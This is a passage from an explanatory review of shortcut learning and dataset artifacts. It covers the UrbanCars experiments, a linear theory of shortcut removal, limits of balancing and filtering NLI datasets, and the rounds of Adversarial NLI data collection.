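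One way to remove a shortcut is to delete training images until it no longer predicts the label. A method called SUBG does this by cutting all groups of images down to the size of the smallest. It needs to know which images follow the shortcut, so Li and colleagues gave it that information for the object, for the background or for both:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Object balanced | Background balanced | Both balanced |
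|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mix | 98% | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| Only the background misleads | 82% | 33% | 94% | 66% |
| Only the object misleads | 86% | 96% | 56% | 71% |
| Both mislead | 28% | 31% | 57% | 65% |

Balancing the training data by object fixed the object shortcut, but accuracy fell from 82% to 33% on images where only the background was misleading. Balancing by background fixed the background shortcut but lowered accuracy on images where only the object was misleading. Balancing by both avoided this trade-off but lowered accuracy on typical images by 27 points. Some combinations of object and background are so rare that cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave only about 80 of the 8,000 training images.

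Losing training data could explain some of the damage, since balancing even one shortcut removes about 90% of the images. It can't explain all of it, because the damage also occurs with group DRO, which keeps every image and gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. When group DRO used information about the object alone, the drop in accuracy from a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 31.4 points. When it used information about the background alone, the drop from a misleading object rose from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

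Other methods try to find the shortcuts without being told about them, and these come closest to adversarial filtering. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that it will learn mainly the shortcut and fail on the images that contradict it. It then trains a second model with extra weight on those failures. The first model plays the role of the adversary model, and small changes to it reversed the outcome:

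| Training of the first model | Drop when the background misleads | Drop when the object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No first model (ordinary training) | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| One pass through the data | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which the network learns. After one pass, its predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After the second pass, both figures were a little over 70%. The first model's mistakes therefore mostly exposed the background shortcut after one pass but exposed the object shortcut better after two. EIIL, another method that relies on an early model's mistakes, showed the same reversal.

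Some methods lowered accuracy even when both shortcuts were misleading. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training photo into another, reduced accuracy in that case from 28% to 10%. It also tripled the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background, to 45 points.

The evidence from natural photos is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test photo, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often mistook other objects for cartons. They then trained networks to rely less on texture or on backgrounds. This worked, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test photos of cartons, so the difference is three photos. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by about as much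 as before.

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and another classifier that weights each layer's output. On UrbanCars, this cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires knowing in advance which kinds of shortcuts to alter, and Li and colleagues left unknown shortcuts to future work.

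### A theory of shortcuts that cancel out

Li and colleagues also called for a theoretical explanation, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, provides one for a simple linear model. Each input has one core feature, such as the shape of the car, and several shortcuts. Every feature has a salience, which measures how strongly it pushes the model toward an answer. For a model fitted by logistic regression to unlimited data, the salience of a feature is

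s = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of training examples in which that feature points to the right label. A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero.

Alavi removes a shortcut by editing the training inputs so that it becomes random, for example by giving every car a random background. The model then learns to ignore it. The other saliences stay the same, and the model's margin on a group of inputs is

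M = core + (remaining shortcuts that point to the right label) − (remaining shortcuts that mislead)

The model classifies the group correctly if M is above zero.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 0.8. This corresponds to a core that is right in 73% of the training examples, while A is right in 82% and B in 69%. The margins are:

| Group | Nothing removed | B removed | A removed | Both removed |
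|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | +3.3 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Only A misleads | +0.3 | **−0.5** | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Only B misleads | +1.7 | +2.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Both mislead | **−1.3** | **−0.5** | +0.2 | +1.0 |

At first, the model fails only when both shortcuts mislead. When only A misleads, B and the core together outweigh it, giving a margin of 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. Removing B lowers that margin to −0.5. The model then fails on two groups instead of one, although its worst margin improves from −1.3 to −0.5. If only A is removed, the model classifies every group correctly.

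Alavi proves that both patterns hold in general. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, never falls as more shortcuts are removed, because the worst group is always the one in which every remaining shortcut misleads, and removing any of them helps it. But a group that was classified correctly becomes misclassified if the removed shortcut had pointed to the right answer and its salience was at least as large as the group's margin.

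The proof also shows that removal can stop once the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, because every group is then classified correctly. In the example, B can stay because 1 is greater than 0.8. Removing the most salient shortcuts first reaches this point with the fewest removals.

In this theory, A has a salience of 1.5 both before and after B is removed. The model seems to rely on A more only because B no longer offsets it. The UrbanCars results partly fit this account. After SUBG balanced the object, accuracy was about the same whether only the background was misleading (33%) or both cues were (31%), as expected if the network had stopped using the object. But ignoring the object should also have raised accuracy when both cues were misleading, and it rose by only about two points there. The background may still have been much stronger than the core, or the smaller training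 set may have made the network worse at recognizing car shapes.

### Shortcuts that hide one another

Researchers need to measure salience to remove the most salient shortcut first. Alavi changes one feature at a time and records how much the model's output moves. A cruder test counts how many predictions change, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1, two shortcuts have 0.8 each, and all three point to the right label in every available example. The output is their sum, 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers it to 1.0, which is still positive, so no prediction changes and the test misses both shortcuts. Reversing both lowers the output to −0.6, which makes the prediction wrong.

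In an experiment with eight shortcuts, the test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while the test based on the size of the output found all eight. A filtering loop that stops when no single edit changes a prediction may therefore stop too early.

Researchers also have to think of a shortcut before they can test for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing these can lead it to exploit unknown ones. Testing a corrected reward model, which scores the outputs of other models, for one bias at a time has the same weakness.

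### How well the theory fits deep networks

The theory assumes that the model is linear, that shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known, and that every training input has been edited. When Alavi edited only half of the inputs in simulations, the model kept some weight on the removed shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted failures occurred. Real shortcuts often occur together, such as a watermark and a style of lighting shared by photos from one website. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of their interactions as unknown.

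Alavi tested the predictions on deep networks, which are not linear. The first test used photos of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with every combination of shortcuts removed and tested each network on every combination of misleading shortcuts.

The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on its worst group when no shortcuts were removed. Removing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Of the 512 changes in group accuracy that the theory covers, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. When Alavi removed a helpful shortcut but left a misleading one, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. Adding up the effects of individual shortcuts predicted the results for combinations almost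 perfectly, although Alavi had made these shortcuts independent.

Removing a helpful shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where all the misleading ones had already been removed, contrary to the prediction that it would do no harm. Without shortcuts, the network could recognize cats and dogs only about 73% of the time, and the helpful ones had been correcting some of its mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell to about 73% once all four shortcuts were removed, so it is unclear how much correlation researchers can remove before too little is left to learn from.

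In the experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi removed four and measured accuracy on images where only some of the other four were misleading. It fell by 42 points on average. The network had learned to ignore the first four shortcuts, but not shortcuts in general.

The second test used photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a stock-photo watermark. The network had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and both the background and the watermark usually matched the label:

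| Group | Nothing removed | Background removed | Watermark removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 91.9% | | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Only the watermark misleads | 97.3% | 93.5% | | 98.4% |
| Worst group | 66.5% | 93.4% | 85.8% | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut made the other more damaging, but only by four to six points. Worst-group accuracy rose with each removal, and removing the background, the more salient shortcut, raised it most. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may be why it recognized the birds so well once the shortcuts were gone.

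Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and got a result similar to Li and colleagues'. JTT reduced the accuracy drop from a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the drop from a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4. Replacing both backgrounds and objects at random brought both drops to about two points or less, with 97.3% accuracy on typical images. SUBG had reached only 71% when it deleted images to balance both shortcuts, so editing images preserved far more useful data. But Alavi could edit these images perfectly because they had been assembled from separate layers.

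The theory covers only shortcuts that already exist, but changing the data can also create new ones. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 cases (43%), even though the models were tested on both hospitals. Diseases were more common at some hospitals than at others, which made the hospital a clue, and the models could recognize hospitals from the images. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose where the hospital pointed to the right answer and fell where it pointed to the wrong one. Deleting X-rays until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but not always.

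### Edits that change the right answer

Editing removes a shortcut safely only if the label stays correct. If an editing program replaces the background of a waterbird and accidentally paints over the bird, the label no longer fits. Builders therefore use a validator, usually another model, to reject such edits. Alavi calculates how many errors the validator can let through before the model starts failing on its worst group:

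δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here δ* is the largest tolerable share of faulty edits among those accepted, p is how often the core indicates the right label, and R is the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts. The function σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts that salience back into a probability. In the example with shortcuts A and B, removing only A leaves R = 0.8 and δ* at about 9%. Removing B as well raises δ* to 50%, because the model then has no shortcut to rely on in place of a weakened core.

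The limit can disappear when the training data contains no noise. Suppose the bird and the watermark match the label in every training image, and the backgrounds are random. Then one faulty edit turns a waterbird into a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird". The watermark still matches every label, but the bird no longer does. A linear model trained until it separates all the examples by the widest possible margin gives the bird no weight, provided that some correct example has the opposite background. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

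This extreme result is fragile. Adding one correct example in which the watermark misleads restores some weight on the bird, as does regularization, which penalizes large weights. Deep networks deteriorated more gradually, but in the bird experiment with only the background removed, 5% faulty edits still lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that the network would tolerate up to 10%. A corrected formula, which accounts for the smaller number of waterbirds, puts the limit at 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the results.

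Inspecting 50 edited examples caught the worst problem, a faulty type of edit that swapped the bird, which Alavi had included deliberately. Without this inspection, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

### Correct edits that are too similar

People can also create counterfactually augmented data by editing examples so that the right answer changes and then updating the labels. In one SNLI example, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "eating something" to "drinking something", which turns entailment into contradiction. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so a model should learn that only the edited word matters.

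Alavi cites Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) as evidence of faulty edits, but the paper is mainly about correct edits that are too similar. In the pizza example, the number of children also matters. But if editors change only verbs, the number stays the same when the label flips, so the number looks as irrelevant as any artifact.

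Joshi and He prove that a linear model learns to ignore artifacts if editors change every feature that determines the label. If editors change only some of these features, the model also learns to ignore the ones left unchanged. In one version of their setup, using edited data is worse than using none when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal.

They then trained RoBERTa on different kinds of edits to SNLI, using 1,400 examples each time:

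| Tested on | Ordinary SNLI examples | Edits that insert words |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Changed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but hurt it on the other two types of edit. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, a much broader category, transferred better. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more kinds of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed.

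The edits also made "not" an even stronger clue to contradiction, because editors, like SNLI's original writers, often created contradictions by adding a negation. On test examples where a negation was misleading, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had also found that training on edited data offered no advantage over training on ordinary examples, and sometimes left models less robust on difficult ones.

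### An automatic adversary that missed the shortcut

Ideally, a program would discover the shortcuts by itself. Alavi built one, called CSI, that trains a neural network (the adversary) to edit images so that a classifier changes its prediction. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, checks each edit and accepts it if it still rates the original label most likely. The classifier then trains on the accepted edits, and a new adversary searches for further weaknesses.

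On the photos of cats and dogs, the adversary learned to erase the animal. Its accepted edits covered 70% to 99% of the image with stripes and green texture, yet CLIP still gave the original label a probability of just over 50%. Across all candidate adversaries, CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal, compared with 92% in the bird experiment with watermarks.

Training on such edits did not remove the real shortcuts. On Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which the background is the only shortcut, swapping the background changed 13.1% of the classifier's predictions before this training and 13.9% afterward. Worst-group accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training. On the cat and dog photos, worst-group accuracy stayed at zero.

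Even when Alavi replaced CLIP with a better validator, based on the true position of each bird or car, the adversary found no useful edits on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, although replacing the background would have changed many predictions. A penalty on large edits may have been one reason, since a background fills most of the image. But in the experiment with watermarked birds, the adversary still did not find the background after Alavi dropped the penalty. These failures come from one design, which Alavi built as a comparison for another method, so they don't show that automatic discovery is impossible.

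The other method, MD-PEEL, was better at finding shortcuts. It compares images the classifier gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently, and uses language models to describe how the settings differ. It then tests each difference by editing images. MD-PEEL correctly identified the background as the shortcut on Waterbirds and found both shortcuts on UrbanCars. With exact editing tools, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars. With AI-generated edits, it reached only 80.0% and 72.0%, partly because many accepted edits left the background largely unchanged.

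For text, choosing which edits to use made little difference. Alavi trained models on MNLI with 12 kinds of rewritten sentences and tested them on HANS. Using all 12 kinds raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while the selections made with CSI and MD-PEEL raised it to 62.3% and 62.8%.

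## How much correlation can be removed before nothing is left to learn

Anyone who removes artifacts repeatedly has to decide when to stop. Gardner and colleagues set the strictest goal, that no single word should predict the label at all. Critics reply that even this would leave artifacts, and that going further would eventually remove what a model is supposed to learn.

### Tasks in which no single word should matter

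Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one simple feature of the input. With two labels, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

where y is a label and xᵢ is usually the presence of a particular word. Take "amazing" in movie reviews. Most real reviews that contain it are positive, and a program for sorting reviews should make use of that. But "amazing" can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader judges it in context. A test of language understanding, they argue, shouldn't reward a model for spotting one word.

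People rarely produce data like this, and a simple model of their bias shows why. Suppose a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative example contains "amazing", the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. Of every 100 examples drawn with that word, all 50 positive ones stay, along with 50 × (1 − r) negative ones. The share of positive examples is then

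50 / (50 + 50 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Without bias the share is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r does. If the writer rejects one in ten, it is 0.526.

To detect such a bias, compare the observed share p̂ among n occurrences of the word with 0.5:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires z to be at least 1.645. A share of 0.526 reaches that threshold after roughly 980 occurrences, while a rejection rate of 1% takes about 107,000. Larger datasets therefore reveal more artifacts, but collecting more data in the same way doesn't change how strong each artifact is.

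In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words above the threshold, even after making the test much stricter to account for a vocabulary of 28,000. Some were common words like "for" and "to", which slightly favor the neutral label. Weak cues like these seem to affect models. The researchers trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The average probability ALBERT gave the label differed between the two groups by 8 to 15 percentage points. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so these words may matter less in full sentences.

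Filtering can reduce these correlations without targeting particular words. The researchers repeated their test on SNLI examples that Swayamdipta and colleagues classify as ambiguous, meaning that a model's confidence in the right label fluctuates during training. These examples had far fewer deviations than a random sample of the same size, both for strong cues and for weak cues in common words. But for extreme cues such as "nobody", deleting examples to balance the labels would remove the word almost entirely from the dataset.

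Editing examples is another option. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove single-word artifacts if they change the label about half the time. Evidence from two datasets fits this. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost no significant correlations remained. In a set of movie reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations were about as common as before.

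### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words doesn't go far enough. Their example is a tiny training set for recognizing sentiment:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so this is a perfect competency problem. A model could label every phrase correctly either by learning what the words mean or by memorizing the four pairs. A model that memorizes "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong, and it can only guess at "good" on its own. Removing this shortcut would require balancing word pairs as well as single words, and longer phrases such as "worst day ever" can cause the same problem.

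Pairs are a real source of artifacts in SNLI. Román Jaimes lists 15 word pairs that each indicate a contradiction more than 85% of the time. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested what happens to pairs when only single words are balanced. They kept every training example but gave some more weight than others, so that the labels would be as even as possible for thousands of words at once. They then measured how far the label shares for an average word, and for an average pair, were from the balanced values:

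| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In all three datasets, individual words became more balanced while pairs of words became less balanced, and on SNLI the imbalance of pairs doubled. This is a direct case of artifacts moving, but the weighting itself may have caused part of it. In SNLI, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Balancing the word completely would mean giving those 13 two-thirds of the total weight of the examples containing it, and any pair of words that happened to occur in them would become a strong clue to the label.

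RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI were still significantly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it didn't. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models recovered the bias through word pairs. A simpler possible explanation is that reweighting removed only about 30% of the single-word imbalance in SNLI. On QNLI, where it removed about 70%, the bias in RoBERTa was no longer significant, although it was already weak before reweighting.

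### Balancing everything

If balancing words is too little, balancing every combination is too much. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with XOR, a function of two binary digits that is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match:

| Input | Correct label | Label added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the data contains only correct labels, neither digit predicts the label by itself, but a model can learn the function from the pairs. Once the pairs are balanced too, every input appears equally often with each label, so a model has nothing left to learn. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes every signal.

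The two examples have the same structure, because "not" reverses "good" and "bad" just as the first digit of XOR reverses the second. But language also has longer phrases, like "not very good", in which a memorized pair misleads. In XOR the pair is the whole input, so knowing its label is the skill to be learned. The labels added to the XOR table are also all wrong. A filter that only deletes examples cannot add labels that contradict the correct ones, so it could balance the pairs only by deleting every example.

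Schwartz and Stanovsky nevertheless expect filtering to tend toward this extreme. Models have quickly solved one filtered benchmark after another, and builders have responded by filtering with stronger models. A fully capable model would delete the examples it solved through understanding along with those it solved through artifacts, leaving no pattern it could use. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of filtering could remove all artifacts while keeping enough signal, and whether any algorithm could find that level. They accept that filtering can remove some artifacts and improve generalization.

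### What makes a correlation spurious

The answer depends on which correlations should be removed. Researchers usually call these spurious, but they use the word in several ways. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on causality. More often, the objection was that a correlation fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or isn't one that people would use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

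Gardner and colleagues avoid such judgments by treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that the judgments are unavoidable. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" and "delicious" both predict a positive review. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" changes a review's sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't. The correlation with "pizza" would also disappear or reverse among reviewers with different tastes.

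Balancing all the words would be difficult even without such preferences. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and every review says that the food was, or wasn't, either delicious or disappointing. The table shows how the use of "wasn't" affects what each word reveals:

| "Wasn't" in positive reviews | "Wasn't" in negative reviews | Reviews with "delicious" that are positive | Reviews with "wasn't" that are negative |
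|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row "delicious" is informative, and in the second "wasn't" is. For both to be uninformative, exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews would have to contain a negation, which wouldn't happen in any natural collection. Even then, changing either word would reverse the meaning. So predicting the label and affecting it are separate properties, and a word can have either one alone. Word counts can't show whether a word affects the label, and Eisenstein concludes that people need to apply knowledge of the task. Dataset builders should concentrate on words like "pizza", which predict the label but can be changed without changing the right answer.

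In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) similarly distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a review, from features like "not", which a model needs but shouldn't rely on alone. They trained RoBERTa on versions of MNLI balanced for one feature at a time, then gradually erased that feature from the model's internal representations. Erasing a meaningless "!!", which they had planted in the data as a clue, did little harm. Erasing the overlap between premise and hypothesis greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples. Overlap is a well-known artifact in this task, but a model still has to compare the words of the two sentences.

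Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and defend some correlations that fail in particular contexts. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A story can contain an unwanted gift or a giant zebra, but a reader who isn't told otherwise should assume the usual case, because texts leave most of their context unstated. A dataset in which gifts please people only half the time would teach a model the wrong default. The researchers make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

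This is a good argument against balancing all the data a model ever sees, but a weaker one against balancing a test, which is meant to show whether a model notices the giant zebra. A language model can also learn the usual case during pretraining. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend relying more on pretraining and less on large training sets for individual tasks. They also recommend adding more examples of negation and sarcasm, and letting models decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

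### What the "no signal" argument assumes

The prediction that filtering leaves nothing to learn assumes that the filter sees the full input and has no outside knowledge of which features are legitimate.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm can identify spurious features from inputs and labels alone. Their example uses images of the digits 0 and 1 in two colors, where the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the color matches it 85% of the time. The label might depend on the shape, with color as an artifact that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Or the label might depend on the color, with shape as an artifact that matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, both accounts produce exactly the same data.

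EIIL, which is designed to infer the shortcut from an early model's mistakes, scored 67% on new images when shape was the real cue but only 18% when color was. A method given the half each image came from scored 66% and 85% in the same two cases, so modest outside information was enough to resolve the ambiguity.

Dataset builders often have such information. Text-only filters, for example, rely on the fact that a question about a picture should require the picture. Builders can also list the features that shouldn't matter. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) did this for SNLI and MNLI in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their list included single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise and the guesses of a hypothesis-only model. Their filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it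 finds the listed features that currently predict each label best, then rejects any new example that contains one.

The filter rejected about 85% of the SNLI-style examples that a language model had written, so the researchers retrained the language model to avoid the patterns the filter targets. They then combined its new examples with a filtered SNLI. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on ordinary SNLI but rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Gains on HANS were as large as 13.3 points. The new training set was much larger than SNLI, but size doesn't seem to explain the result, because BERT scored only 81.8% on SNLI-hard when trained on an even larger version that kept all of SNLI.

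The list of patterns to filter has to suit the subject: *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter on inferences about company reports, but added the number of financial terms in the hypothesis. It also found that stricter settings lowered the correlations further but deleted more examples. Some patterns are too common to delete altogether. In 88.5% of MNLI's entailment examples, the premise and hypothesis share more than two words, according to *UNMASK* (2026), which tests which correlations models exploit. As with Audit-Prune, unlisted patterns can remain, so this approach avoids the "no signal" problem but doesn't guarantee clean data.

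Even a filter without such a list can leave enough to learn from if it stops early. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the most ambiguous third of SNLI, selected by the same method that had reduced the single-word correlations. The model scored 63.5% on NLI Diagnostics, an independently built test, compared with 61.8% when trained on all of SNLI and 60.4% when trained on a random third. Its accuracy on SNLI itself didn't fall.

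Removing correlations does weaken the usable signal. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much a given model can learn about the labels from the inputs, and finds less in SNLI's ambiguous examples than in its easy ones. But signal can remain even when training fails. RoBERTa learned nothing from a set of ambiguous WinoGrande examples. After Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of them with easy ones, the model reached higher accuracy on WinoGrande than it did when trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again.

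## Writing new examples against an updated model, round after round

Filtering and reweighting can only use the examples already in a dataset, and SNLI has too few counterexamples for a word like "nobody." The alternative is to have people write the missing examples. In dynamic adversarial data collection, they write them by trying to fool a model that researchers retrain after every round.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented an online platform for this kind of work. They expect that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" as long as earlier rounds still count, because people will keep exploiting whatever the model gets wrong.

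### How a round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected the best-known dataset of this kind, ANLI, in three rounds. Each round went like this:

1. A crowdworker gets a short passage and a label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. The model classifies the hypothesis immediately, and the worker sees how probable it considers each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it may have failed, and earns a bonus if other people confirm the label.
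4. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks ties.
5. The researchers train a new model on all the data so far and start the next round with new passages.

In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral.

The test sets contain only confirmed failures of the model. The training sets also include attempts that the model got right, which nobody checked.

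Retraining the model should keep writers from overusing a trick. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hypotheses containing "not", of which 800 don't follow from their passage and 200 do. A model trained on it learns to predict that hypotheses with "not" don't follow. Writers notice, and in each round they add 200 that do. After three rounds, the counts are even at 800 each. A model retrained after every round would then gain little by relying on the word, so the writers have to look for another weakness. If the model is never retrained, the same trick keeps fooling it and earning the writers bonuses. If they use it for six rounds, 1,400 of the 2,200 hypotheses with "not" follow from their passage, and the word predicts the opposite label.

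AFLite gets similar protection from recomputing its scores. But writers can correct only the weaknesses they find, and their own habits can introduce new patterns.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same and round 2 |
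| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| New training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Checkers confirmed the model's error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

FEVER consists of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

The rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half after the first round, but retraining may not account for all of the drop. Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and gave writers twice as many tries, which allowed more failed attempts on difficult passages. The model type and the limit on tries stayed the same between rounds 2 and 3, and the rate on Wikipedia passages then fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

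Checkers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and 49% in rounds 2 and 3. As the model improved, a larger share of its apparent errors came from writers' mistakes or from examples with no clear answer. Wrong labels accumulate in filtered test sets in a similar way, but here the checkers kept most of these faulty examples out of the test data.

To see how far each round helped, the researchers trained models with and without the earlier rounds. Guessing would score about 33%:

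| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT, with round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| BERT, with rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| BERT, with all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa, with round 1 added | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
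| RoBERTa, with rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, with all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa's lowest scores are partly due to selection, because writers chose the examples in rounds 2 and 3 to fool it. BERT's scores are a fairer measure of those rounds. Adding a round to BERT's training data raised its score on that round's test by about 13 points, but raised its score on later rounds by at most four. Training therefore mostly fixed the weaknesses that writers had already found, and the next round exposed others. BERT's score on round 1 stayed the same when the researchers added round 3, so the earlier fixes lasted.

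The writers' choice of topics also shifted. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), an expert classified 500 examples from each round. Numbers or quantities were involved in 38% of those from round 1, 32% from round 2, and 10% or 17% from round 3 (the paper gives both figures). The paper describes this pattern as expected, because writers settle on whatever the current model finds hard, and a model trained on round 1 should get better with numbers. But the change of sources explains some of the drop in round 3, since only 42% of its passages contained numbers, compared with about 73% in earlier rounds.

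### New artifacts in the new data

A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing, so the artifacts it had learned from the older datasets didn't help. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, which shows that the new hypotheses had artifacts of their own. These artifacts weakened from round to round, which is some evidence of convergence, although the change of passages may have contributed.

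On rounds 2 and 3, the full model beat the hypothesis-only model by less than three points. The researchers conclude that the tests are extremely hard. They are especially hard for RoBERTa, because writers looked for examples that it gets wrong when given both the premise and the hypothesis.

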